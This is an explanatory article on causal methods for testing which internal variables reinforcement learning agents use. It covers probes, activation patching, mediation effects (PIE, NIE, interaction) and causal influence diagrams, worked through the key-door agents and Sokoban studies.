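# How to test which internal variables a reinforcement learning agent uses to obtain reward

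## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software (the agent) acts in an environment and receives a numerical score (the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. The total reward measures how well a trained agent does its task, but indicates much less about how the agent does it, and in particular which facts about its surroundings it responds to. This matters because an agent can do well in training by relying on something that happens to coincide with reward there, and then fail when conditions change.

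*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An agent moves around a grid-like room that contains a key and a door. A reward lies behind the door, and picking it up ends the episode (one run of the task). The door is open at the start of some episodes and closed in others, and the agent needs the key to get through a closed door. The researchers trained agent A on both kinds of room and agent B only on rooms with a closed door. Both then succeeded almost every time, A with a probability of 0.977 and B with a probability of 0.991.

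But the agents behave differently. Agent B fetches the key whether the door is open or closed, while agent A nearly always fetches it when the door is closed and only about half the time when it is open. We couldn't tell from the success rates that only agent A takes the door into account, and agent B's rate is in fact slightly higher.

### How an agent and its environment affect each other

Déletang and colleagues describe any such agent with a perception-action loop, which has four variables at each time step t:

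- the world state wₜ, which is everything true of the environment at that moment, such as where the key is and whether the door is open;
- the observation oₜ, the part of the world state that reaches the agent;
- the memory state mₜ, which is whatever the agent carries inside it from one step to the next;
- the action aₜ, for example a step to the left.

Each variable depends on the ones before it, with some randomness:

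wₜ ~ P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)  
oₜ ~ P(oₜ | wₜ)  
mₜ ~ P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, oₜ)  
aₜ ~ P(aₜ | mₜ)

The first line means that the last state of the world and the agent's last action together set the probabilities for the new state. The other lines read the same way. The first two lines describe the environment, and the last two describe the agent's policy, which is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Here the policy is usually a neural network.

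Reward is a number that the environment returns to the agent. In the key-door room, the agent receives it once, at the end. Other tasks give reward at several points along the way. One example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gained 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 for every step and 1 for every box removed from a target.

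In this loop, a fact about the world can influence the agent's action only through an observation and then the memory state. The state of the door, for example, is part of w, and in the equations a does not depend directly on w. An experimenter can therefore look for the door's influence in the observations and the memory state.

An agent can also, in effect, store information outside itself, because its actions change the world and the changed world produces its next observation. Déletang and colleagues found this in an agent whose network had no memory layer. The agent saw a cue at the start of a corridor and had to turn the correct way at the end, which it did by using its position in the corridor to record the cue. Someone who only watched it succeed might well have concluded that it held the cue in internal memory.

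The randomness in the loop can also be controlled, at least in simulation. The same researchers rewrite the four equations as ordinary functions that take a random seed ω as an extra input. Fixing the seed makes the whole episode deterministic, so an experimenter can rewind it, change one thing and run it again.

### Two senses of "internal variable"

"Internal variable" has two meanings in this field. It can mean an intermediate state of the task, between the start of an episode and the reward, such as whether the agent has picked up a key. It can also mean an activation, which is a number that the agent's neural network computes while processing an input. A network may contain thousands or millions of activations.

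Researchers ask the same causal question about both, which is whether information about some earlier fact passes through the variable to affect behaviour or reward. Déletang and colleagues restrict their experiments to the environment and the agent's behaviour, but point out that an experimenter could also intervene directly on the agent's internal state. For networks in general, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, propose treating the network's computation as a causal graph, in which any component between input and output may carry the input's effect to the output.

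A task state has a plain meaning because a person chose to define it ("has the key"), but choosing the right one is hard. Activations are easier to work with in that an experimenter can observe and set all of them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a neural network is a closed system that allows this, which is seldom true of a patient or an economy. However, activations have no obvious meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. The variable of interest may therefore be a whole layer, a group of neurons, or a direction (a weighted combination of many activations).

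A finding about a task state also doesn't automatically apply to the network. The key opens the door because of how the room works, and would do so even if no activation in the agent encoded that it was holding the key. An experiment can therefore show that reward depends on the key without showing that the policy encodes whether the agent has it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

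Causal questions come in three levels, and evidence that answers one level may be useless for the next.

Two variables are associated when observing one changes the probability of the other. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a customer who buys toothpaste and is therefore more likely to buy floss as well, which sales records are enough to establish. The usual notation is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that one has observed X.

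Intervention concerns what happens if somebody changes something. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" The notation is P(Y | do(X = x)), where the do-operator means that the experimenter sets X to x from outside, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.

A counterfactual question is about how a past event would have gone if something had been different. One example is whether aspirin stopped a person's headache. Answering it requires considering the same person on the same day without the aspirin, which no one can observe directly.

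The key-door room shows why results can differ between levels. Suppose an analyst has only a record of agent A's ordinary episodes. The key looks irrelevant in this record because agent A mostly leaves it when the door is already open, so episodes without the key end in reward about as often as episodes with it. If the analyst intervenes and keeps the key from the agent whether or not the door is open, success drops sharply. The record is accurate, but it covers only episodes in which the agent chose whether to take the key.

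Suppose that in one episode the door was closed and agent A fetched the key. The intervention result does not settle whether it would have fetched the key had the door been open, since agent A fetches the key in some open rooms and not in others. The analyst needs to rerun the episode with the same starting positions and random seed, changing only the door. This is possible in a simulator but generally not for an agent acting in the physical world, where the analyst has to rely on a model of how such agents behave.

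According to *Causal Machine Learning*, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Even unlimited observational data cannot replace an experiment unless the analyst also makes assumptions about what causes what.

### Mediators, probes, patching and steering

A mediator is a variable on a causal path between a cause and an outcome. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses scurvy as an example. What a sailor eats affects his intake of vitamin C, which affects whether he falls ill. To test whether food affects the illness other than through vitamin C, a researcher would hold the intake fixed and vary the food. Comparing sailors who happen to have the same intake can give a different answer, even the opposite one, because those sailors may differ in other ways that affect their health.

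A pathway claim says that an agent's behaviour or reward depends on some fact through a named mediator. For example, "The state of the door affects agent A's reward through its decision to fetch the key" is a pathway claim. Such a claim is true only if every link holds. Agent B also needs the key when the door is closed, so the link from key to reward holds. But the state of the door does not affect whether B fetches the key, so the pathway fails. Quantifying the effect that passes through a mediator is a separate problem, and a more delicate one than it may seem.

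Three tools recur in work on the network side.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used probes to study an AlphaZero agent that plays the board game Hex. They labelled boards by whether they contained a certain pattern of pieces, recorded the network's activations on each board, and trained the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone.

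**Activation patching** replaces activations in one run of the network with those from another run and measures the change in behaviour. Geiger and colleagues call it an interchange intervention and explain it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result in a particular location, and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation from that location, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is correct, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

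A **steering vector** is a vector that researchers add to a network's activations to push it towards representing or doing something. The simplest version adds the same vector every time. Taufeeque and colleagues use a more careful one, which starts from a probe with weights p and makes the smallest change to the activations h that brings the probe's output up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

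If the output is already at α or above, the formula leaves the activations as they were.

### Correlated, readable and used

These tools support different claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. The table lists these claims, using the state of the door as the example.

| Claim | What it means for the door | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
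| Correlated with behaviour | The agent tends to act differently in open and closed rooms | Records of ordinary episodes |
| Readable from the network | A classifier can recover the state of the door from the activations | A probe, tested on fresh episodes |
| Used by the policy | The agent acts differently because the information about the door is different | An intervention on the door, or on the activations thought to represent it |

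A variable can be readable from an agent's activations even if the agent doesn't use it. Agent B sees the door, so its activations may well contain the door's state even though its decision to fetch the key doesn't depend on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing later in the network uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that a probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information, because researchers train the probe on the activations of a model that has already been trained.

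Geiger and colleagues use a small network to prove that a probe can read a variable from a unit that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and has three internal units. The first unit computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third holds z. The output copies the second unit and gives the others a weight of zero. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit on every input. On the input (1, 2, 3), that unit holds 3 and the output is 6. Patching in 9, the unit's value from a run on (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6.

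Trained agents show the same gap, though less cleanly. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on their Sokoban agent, edited its activations to change each probe's output, and counted how often the agent's actions changed to match. A probe for the direction in which the agent would leave a given square had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 72.3, but editing along it had the intended effect in only 7.1% of cases. A probe for the direction in which a box would move had an F1 score of 86.4, and edits had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. Judged by probe scores alone, the two variables would have looked fairly similar.

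The policy may still use the information even when a figure of this kind is low. The researchers edited the activations for one square at a time, and suggest that contradictory information about the other squares may have remained in the network and interfered. Strong edits have the opposite problem, because they can disrupt the agent so badly that it acts at random. A good test therefore measures whether behaviour changes in the specific way the new value implies, because a change alone is weak evidence.

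Probes can also fail on activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the corresponding parts flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore not enough to rule a variable out. The information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read, or the activations may carry an intermediate signal that is not yet a count.

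Probes are still useful for finding, with little effort, candidates to test by intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that some of the features a probe relies on also matter to the model. Removing these changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. However, the probe's accuracy does not distinguish the two kinds of feature. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another study of a Sokoban agent, first probes for concepts that a plan would require, then examines how plans form in the agent's activations, and finally edits those activations to check that the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

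## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a mediator

An experiment may show that a mediator carries part of an effect without showing how large that part is. No single number describes the size well when the mediator matters a great deal in some circumstances and not at all in others. The key-door room illustrates the problem. Each of its variables has only two values, and the published estimates are detailed enough for a reader to redo the calculation.

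### The key-door experiment

In each episode, Déletang and colleagues placed the agent and the key at random and left the door open or closed at random. Both agents had the same kind of network, including a layer that served as memory, but agent B, unlike agent A, had never met an open door in training. The researchers described each episode with three variables:

- D, whether the door is open or closed at the start;
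- K, whether the agent picks up the key;
- R, which is 1 if the agent collects the reward and 0 if it doesn't.

They wanted to know whether the state of the door affects the reward by way of the key, which they write as D → K → R. From simulated episodes they estimated these probabilities:

| Probability of | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, all ordinary episodes | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Reward, episodes in which the agent took the key | 0.974 | 0.993 |
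| Reward, episodes in which the agent left the key | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| Reward under do(K = yes) | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Reward under do(K = no) | 0.497 | 0.334 |
| Taking the key under do(D = closed) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Taking the key under do(D = open) | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| Reward, episodes with a closed door | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Reward, episodes with an open door | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Reward along the path, f(closed) | 0.978 | 0.992 |
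| Reward along the path, f(open) | 0.744 | 0.991 |

The researchers worked backwards along the path from door to key to reward. They first compared the two interventions on K. Having the key raises agent A's chance of reward by 0.979 − 0.497 = 0.482, although in ordinary episodes agent A does slightly better without it. They then compared the two interventions on D. Closing the door raises agent A's chance of taking the key by 0.998 − 0.513 = 0.485. For agent B the difference is only 0.002.

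They then chained the two links together:

f(d) = Σₖ P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) · P(K = k | do(D = d))

The formula takes the chance that the agent picks up the key when the door is in state d, and combines it with the chance of reward with and without the key. For agent A:

f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978  
f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

(The published table labels 0.744 as P(D = o), but the calculation shows that it is f(open).) The effect along the path is f(closed) − f(open), which is 0.2338 for agent A and 0.0014 for agent B. Déletang and colleagues conclude that agent A uses the whole path from door to key to reward, while agent B uses only the link from key to reward.

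The contrast between the agents is large enough to be convincing, even without confidence intervals. But agent A collects the reward slightly less often when the door is closed, even though the effect of 0.2338 means that closing the door seems to raise its reward by 23 percentage points along this path. Closing the door must therefore also lower the reward along some other path, and the chained formula doesn't measure by how much.

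### The parts of a total effect

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete accounting of an effect. Let a′ be the baseline condition and a the new one. M(a′) and M(a) are the mediator's values under those conditions. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the condition is a but the mediator has the value it would have had under a′.

In the key-door room, the baseline a′ is an open door and the new condition a is a closed one. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the reward in a closed room when the agent has the key only if it would have taken it with the door open. This combination doesn't occur in an ordinary episode, because the agent would have to see a closed door but act toward the key as if the door were open. An experimenter can still produce it by setting K.

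Five quantities follow. Where outcomes vary from episode to episode, each Y is an average.

- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′), the whole change in the outcome.
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), the change when only the mediator takes its new value.
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), the change when everything except the mediator takes its new value.
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome lost when only the mediator goes back to its baseline value.
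- Interaction: INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

The total effect is then

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

and since NIE = PIE + INT, it also equals PDE + NIE.

A simple test case is the network from Geiger and colleagues that computes x + y, stores the result, and then adds z. Changing the input from a baseline of (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. Putting the new stored value into the baseline run gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the pure indirect effect (PIE) is 12 − 6 = 6. Putting the old stored value into the new run gives 3 + 6 = 9, so the natural indirect effect (NIE) is 15 − 9 = 6. The two indirect effects are equal, so the interaction is zero, and the remaining 3 is the direct effect of z.

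Now suppose the network multiplies by z at the end instead of adding it. The output rises from 9 to 54, a total effect of 45. Putting the new stored value into the baseline run gives 9 × 3 = 27, so the PIE is 18. Putting the old stored value into the new run gives 3 × 6 = 18, so the NIE is 36. The PDE is 9 and the interaction is 18. Both 18 and 36 are defensible answers to how much of the 45 passes through the stored value, because changing the stored value has twice as much effect on the output when z is 6 as when it is 3.

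These ideas come from epidemiology and statistics. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined pure effects in 1992, and Judea Pearl gave natural effects a general definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Pearl points out that a researcher can measure a direct effect by holding every intermediate variable constant, but can't isolate an indirect effect in a nonlinear system by holding variables constant. Setting the mediator to the value it would have had under the other condition solves this problem.

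The names differ between authors. Pearl's "natural indirect effect", whose formula appears in *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019), is the effect of changing only the mediator while the condition stays at baseline. This is the PIE in the list above. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, who uses the same name for the version with the condition at its new value. Anyone comparing two studies should check the formulas, since the same name may refer to different quantities.

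### Agent A reworked

Déletang and colleagues did not report these five quantities, but a reader can reconstruct them for agent A from the published table by making two assumptions. The first is that doors are open and closed equally often. The table supports this, because the average of 0.960 and 0.995 is 0.9775, nearly the same as the overall success rate of 0.977. The second is that an agent never gets the reward when the door is closed and it has no key, which is how the room is supposed to work.

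Under do(K = no), all of agent A's successes must then come from open rooms. Those are half of all rooms, so its success rate there is 0.497 / 0.5 = 0.994. In closed rooms, agent A takes the key with probability 0.998 and succeeds with probability 0.960, so its success rate with the key is 0.960 / 0.998 = 0.962. Its success rate of 0.979 under do(K = yes) is the average over open and closed rooms, so its success rate in open rooms with the key is 2 × 0.979 − 0.962 = 0.996.

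| Agent A's chance of reward (reconstructed) | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Door closed | 0.962 | 0 |

We can check these figures by using them to calculate agent A's success rate in open rooms. Agent A takes the key in 51.3% of those rooms, which gives a success rate of 0.995, the same as the published value.

The effects of closing the door follow:

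- The PIE is about 0. If the door stays open but agent A takes the key as often as it would with the door closed, its success rate goes from 0.995 to 0.996.
- The PDE is about −0.50. If the door closes but agent A takes the key only as often as it would with the door open, it succeeds with a probability of 0.513 × 0.962 = 0.494.
- The NIE is about +0.47, the difference between 0.960 and 0.494.
- The interaction is also about +0.47, since the PIE is nearly zero.
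- The total effect is 0.960 − 0.995 = −0.035.

If agent A did not change its behaviour, it would lose half of its rewards when the door is closed. But it fetches the key and recovers nearly all of them. These two large effects almost cancel, so the reward looks independent of the door in records of ordinary episodes.

The reconstruction assumes that agent A's choice to fetch the key is unrelated to anything else that affects its success. This may be slightly wrong, because when the door is open, agent A may take the key mainly in rooms where the key lies on its way, and those rooms may be easier. The error can't be large, because agent A succeeds in about 96% of closed rooms once it has the key. The NIE could range only from 0.45 to 0.48.

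The published figure of 0.234 is the average of the PIE (0.001) and the NIE (0.467), because P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) averages over open and closed rooms. The chained formula therefore mixes rooms where the key is useless with rooms where it is essential, and its result depends on the proportion of each. If nine rooms in ten had open doors, the formula would give about 0.05 for the same policy. A reader who saw only that number might conclude that agent A made little use of the key, even though the agent would still fetch the key almost every time it needed it.

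The effect that remains when the mediator is held constant, called the controlled direct effect, also depends on the value at which it is held. Closing the door lowers agent A's success by 0.034 if the agent always has the key and by 0.994 if it never does.

For agent B the same calculation gives a PIE and an NIE of 0.002 or less, so the conclusion that it lacks the path D → K → R stands. The calculation also gives agent B a success rate of only about two thirds in open rooms without the key, but this is weak evidence that agent B can't cope without a key even when it doesn't need one. Agent B almost never leaves the key behind, so ordinary episodes contain very few examples. Déletang and colleagues also used a flat prior, which in effect adds one success and one failure to every count, so a single rewarded episode would produce an estimate of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two thirds.

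### Patching a clean run and patching a corrupted run

The same arithmetic applies inside a network, where the mediator is an activation and activation patching does the intervening. Researchers usually call the new input "clean" and the baseline input "corrupted". They can then patch in either direction:

- In denoising, they run the network on the corrupted input and insert the activation from the clean run.
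- In noising, they run the network on the clean input and insert the activation from the corrupted run.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising measures the PIE and noising measures the NIE, so the results differ by exactly the interaction. Noising is more common, so many published scores for a component's importance include an interaction term that the researchers did not report separately.

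Denoising tests whether changing this component alone is enough to shift the output, and noising tests whether the output suffers when this component alone lacks the new information. In the key-door room, an experimenter who only gave agent A the key in open rooms would conclude that the key has no effect, while one who only took it away in closed rooms would conclude that it fully determines the outcome.

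### Bypass routes and the recanting witness

An interaction can arise only if information also reaches the outcome by a route that avoids the mediator. In the key-door room this bypass is physical, since a closed door blocks the way whatever the agent does about the key. In a network the bypass is often part of the design. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which passes on to later layers. When a researcher patches one component, the outputs that earlier components added to the stream can still reach later layers without going through it, so every component of a transformer has a bypass, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out.

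Bypasses also create a deeper problem when a variable lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator. Such a variable is called a "recanting witness", and Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl described the problem in 2005. Suppose that the state of the door changes where agent A is standing after five steps, and that its position then affects both whether it takes the key and how quickly it reaches the reward. To isolate the effect that passes through the key, the position would need its closed-door value when it influences the decision about the key, and its open-door value when it influences the walk to the reward. The agent cannot be in both places at once, so ordinary experiments that set variables to fixed values cannot recover the effect along the path.

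Using a simulator or a neural network partly solves this problem, because the experimenter can run both conditions, record the mediator in one and insert it in the other. The experimenter can then compute both the PIE and the NIE, but they can differ, so the experimenter still has to choose which to report.

The size of the gap depends on three things, according to a result that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for transformers. Write δ_M for the change in the mediator's output between the two inputs, and δ_B for the change in what the bypass carries. Then

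INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ measures the average curvature of the rest of the network, meaning how far its response departs from a straight line. In the multiplying network above, the stored value changes by 6, z changes by 3, and the relevant curvature is 1, which gives the interaction of 18. The interaction vanishes if the mediator doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if the two simply add up in everything that comes afterwards.

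It follows that researchers can shrink the interaction by choosing two inputs that are nearly the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking the attention heads of several language models, once by NIE and once by PIE. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text.) They measured how far the rankings agreed with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

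| Model | Task | Difference between the two prompts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Making a verb agree with its subject | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | Naming the right one of two people | The names change places | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | Naming the right one of two people | All the names are new | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | Naming the right one of two people | All the names are new | 0.15 |
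| GPT-2 XL | Completing a range of years | A different starting year | 0.10 |

The two patching methods give nearly the same results at the top of the table, but at the bottom they identify almost entirely different heads as important.

The GPT-2 models were trained to predict text, without reinforcement learning, so these correlations are weak evidence of how large the interaction would be in a game-playing agent. But the definitions apply to any network, and a researcher can measure the interaction directly by patching in both directions.

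Near-identical inputs can also hide part of the mechanism. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition behave much the same way in both runs and receive low scores. The comparison detects these heads only when the corrupted prompt contains no repetition, and then most of their effect is interaction. A small interaction may therefore mean that the prompts were too similar to reveal part of the mechanism.

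A method can also perform well on artificial test networks without handling the interaction correctly, if those networks contain little or no interaction. The same study examined 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, which other researchers use to check whether interpretability methods find the right components. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and every pair of inputs.

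### Why redundant components look unimportant

Imagine two components that are both on for the clean input and off for the corrupted one, and an output that is either 1 or 0. The scores for one of the components depend on how the network combines them:

| How the output depends on the two components | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 | +1 |

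When either of two components is enough to produce an effect, removing one from a clean run changes nothing because the other still produces it. A researcher who noises them one at a time will score both at zero and may discard the entire mechanism. Denoising finds these components easily but misses components that work only together.

GPT-2 small contains examples of each kind. On the task of naming the right person, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored heads by how much they increase the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. One head that copies the correct name into the answer had the highest PIE of all 144 heads (2.575) but ranked only twelfth by NIE (0.294). Another head, which helps detect that a name has already occurred, ranked second by NIE (1.082) but nineteenth by PIE (0.020).

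A negative interaction doesn't prove redundancy. Earlier research on this task had identified "backup" heads, which seemed to take over when the main name-copying heads were disabled. Four of them behave much like the main heads and have a negative interaction, as one would expect of a substitute. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the main heads together, three of the four had about the same effect as before, while the effect of a different backup head, whose interaction was close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A single head's interaction score measures its dependence on the rest of the network as a whole, so it can't identify which other head could replace it.

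Researchers have to disable components together to find out how their effects combine. When GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years, removing one of its early processing blocks lowered the score by 0.374, and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum, because each block partly compensates when only the other is removed. When one component feeds another, removing both tends to lower the score by less than the sum, since removing the earlier component already deprives the later one of its input.

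Disabling a group of components can lower a model's score more than disabling a larger group that contains it. Disabling the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for producing the right name lowered the score by 4.75, while disabling all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the score when the 26 were active, but pushed the model towards the wrong name when the 26 were disabled.

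Testing every combination of components would settle such questions, but n components have 2ⁿ combinations, which is too many to test in all but very small networks. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about which components do similar work. They especially need one to interpret negative results, because if disabling a single activation leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, the policy may not use the information that activation carries, or may hold a second copy elsewhere.

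### Effects that carry over in time

So far each mediator has had one value per episode. But an agent acts over many steps, and a mediator's value at one step can affect the state of the world, the mediator's later values, and later rewards.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, extend the accounting to this case. Their model is close to the perception-action loop. At each step there is a state, an action, a mediator that the action influences, and a reward. The state, the action and the mediator together set the probabilities for the reward and for the next state. They compare a new policy with a control policy and split the difference in average reward into four parts. To do so, they imagine five versions of the process, each of which differs from the one before it in a single respect:

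1. The new policy chooses every action.
2. As in version 1 up to the current step. At that step the control policy chooses the action, but the mediator behaves as if the new policy had chosen it.
3. As in version 1 up to the current step, where the control policy now determines both the action and the mediator.
4. The control policy chooses every action. Before the current step, the mediators behave as if the new policy had chosen the actions.
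5. The control policy determines everything throughout.

The drop in reward from version 1 to version 2 is the immediate direct effect, the drop from 2 to 3 is the immediate mediation effect, the drop from 3 to 4 is the delayed direct effect, and the drop from 4 to 5 is the delayed mediation effect. The four effects add up to the total effect by construction.

Ge and colleagues applied this to a study of 1,565 medical interns in the United States, in which the "policy" was a rule for sending notifications to people's phones. On each day of the six-month study, an intern received a notification with a probability of 0.75. The reward was the intern's own rating of their mood, and the mediators were the number of steps they walked and the hours they slept. Compared with sending nothing, the notifications changed the average mood score as follows:

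| Effect | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate direct | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| Immediate mediation | −0.000 | 0.001 |
| Delayed direct | −0.085 | 0.034 |
| Delayed mediation | −0.008 | 0.004 |
| Total | −0.100 | 0.041 |

Nearly all of the effect was delayed, so analyzing each day in isolation would have shown no effect, even though the notifications slightly worsened people's mood overall. In simulations, methods designed for a single step also gave biased estimates of the immediate effects whenever actions influenced later states.

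The recanting witness problem also arises here and is hard to avoid. A good mood today may lead somebody to exercise tomorrow, and may also improve tomorrow's mood directly. The state therefore lies both on paths through later mediators and on paths around them. Ge and colleagues deal with this by drawing each mediator at random from the distribution it would have under the new policy in the current state, rather than using the exact value each person would have had. This makes it possible to estimate the effects, but slightly changes their meaning. They describe what happens on average when the mediator follows a different distribution, rather than what would have happened to an individual.

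Their split also has to assign the interaction to one of the effects. With only one step, the immediate mediation effect is the PIE, so the interaction becomes part of the direct effect. The delayed effects follow the same pattern. Some of the −0.085 may therefore depend on how people's activity and sleep combined with the notifications, despite the label "direct".

The problem is even harder when several mediators influence one another. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* that the number of possible paths through any one mediator grows faster than exponentially with the number of mediators. They define an effect for each mediator, divide it into an immediate and a delayed part, and obtain exact formulas by assuming that every relationship is linear. This assumption may be a fair approximation for sleep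 and mood, but it would fail badly for agent A, because a linear model without interaction terms gives the key the same value in every room.

Carryover makes the timing of an intervention on a trained agent important. Withholding the key from agent A for one step has little effect if it can pick up the key on the next. Similarly, if an experimenter patches the activation that represents the door at a single step while the door remains in view, the agent may read the door's state again from its next observation. The patch would then have a small effect even if the policy relied on that activation at every step. Repeating the patch at each step prevents this, but any change the agent has already made to the world, such as where it is standing, will still carry information to later steps.

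## What theory says a successful agent must respond to

Some conclusions about an agent follow from its task and performance, without an experiment. If closing a door changes which action earns the most reward, and an agent nearly always picks the best action, then information about the door must somehow affect its decisions. Theorists have made this reasoning precise in two ways. Those who study incentives use a diagram of a single task to derive which variables an optimal policy depends on or acts through. Those who study world models derive how much an agent's policy must encode about the environment if the agent performs well across many goals or conditions.

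### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes connected by arrows from causes to effects. Chance nodes represent facts about the environment, a decision node represents the agent's choice, and utility nodes represent the quantities the agent should maximise, such as reward. An arrow into the decision node means the agent observes that variable before choosing. The diagram doesn't specify how the agent chooses. Adding a policy, which does, turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model.

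Consider an invented variant of the key-door room. The agent can't see the door, but it can see a lamp that is on when the door is closed. It can also see the colour of the walls, which the designer picks at random. It then decides whether to fetch the key or go straight to the door, and leaves tracks on the floor as it walks. Getting through the door earns 1 point, and the detour to the key costs 0.1. The arrows are:

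- door → lamp → decision
- wall colour → decision
- decision → key → reward
- decision → tracks
- door → reward
- decision → reward (the cost of the detour)

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define four properties that a variable in such a diagram can have:

- It has value of information if the agent could earn more by observing it before deciding.
- It has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that setting the variable from outside would change the decision in at least some circumstances.
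- It has value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing how the variable behaves.
- It has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, the decision affects the reward by way of that variable. This corresponds to a natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense, where only the variable changes and everything else stays at baseline.

Each property has a test that uses only the arrows. To test for value of information, you add an arrow from the variable to the decision if there isn't one already, and treat the decision and all the agent's other observations as known. You then look for an open path between the variable and the reward, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head blocks the path unless it, or something it affects, is known. Any other variable along the path blocks it only if that variable is known.

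The lamp passes because the path lamp ← door → reward is open. The wall colour fails because its paths through the decision to the key or the reward are blocked at the decision, which is known, and its longer path through the decision, lamp and door is blocked at the lamp.

The test for a response incentive starts by deleting the arrows from observations that failed the previous test. A variable passes if the remaining arrows lead from it to the decision. The door passes even though the agent never sees it, because arrows lead from the door to the lamp and from the lamp to the decision. In the same reduced diagram, a variable can have value of control if arrows lead from it to the reward. An instrumental control incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the reward.

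| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Lamp | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Wall colour | No | No | No | No |
| Having the key | Not applicable | No | Possible | Possible |
| Tracks | Not applicable | No | No | No |

The table has "possible" rather than "yes" because passing a test means only that some choice of probabilities and rewards consistent with the arrows would give the variable that property. With the numbers above and an accurate lamp, the door has a response incentive. Fetching the key earns 0.9 instead of 0 when the door is closed, and leaving it earns 1 instead of 0.9 when the door is open. But if the detour didn't reduce the reward, always fetching the key, as Agent B did, would also be optimal, and the response incentive would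 disappear.

A "no" means only that at least one optimal policy ignores the variable. A trained agent may still have learned another optimal policy that depends on it, such as one that uses the wall colour to choose between two equally good routes.

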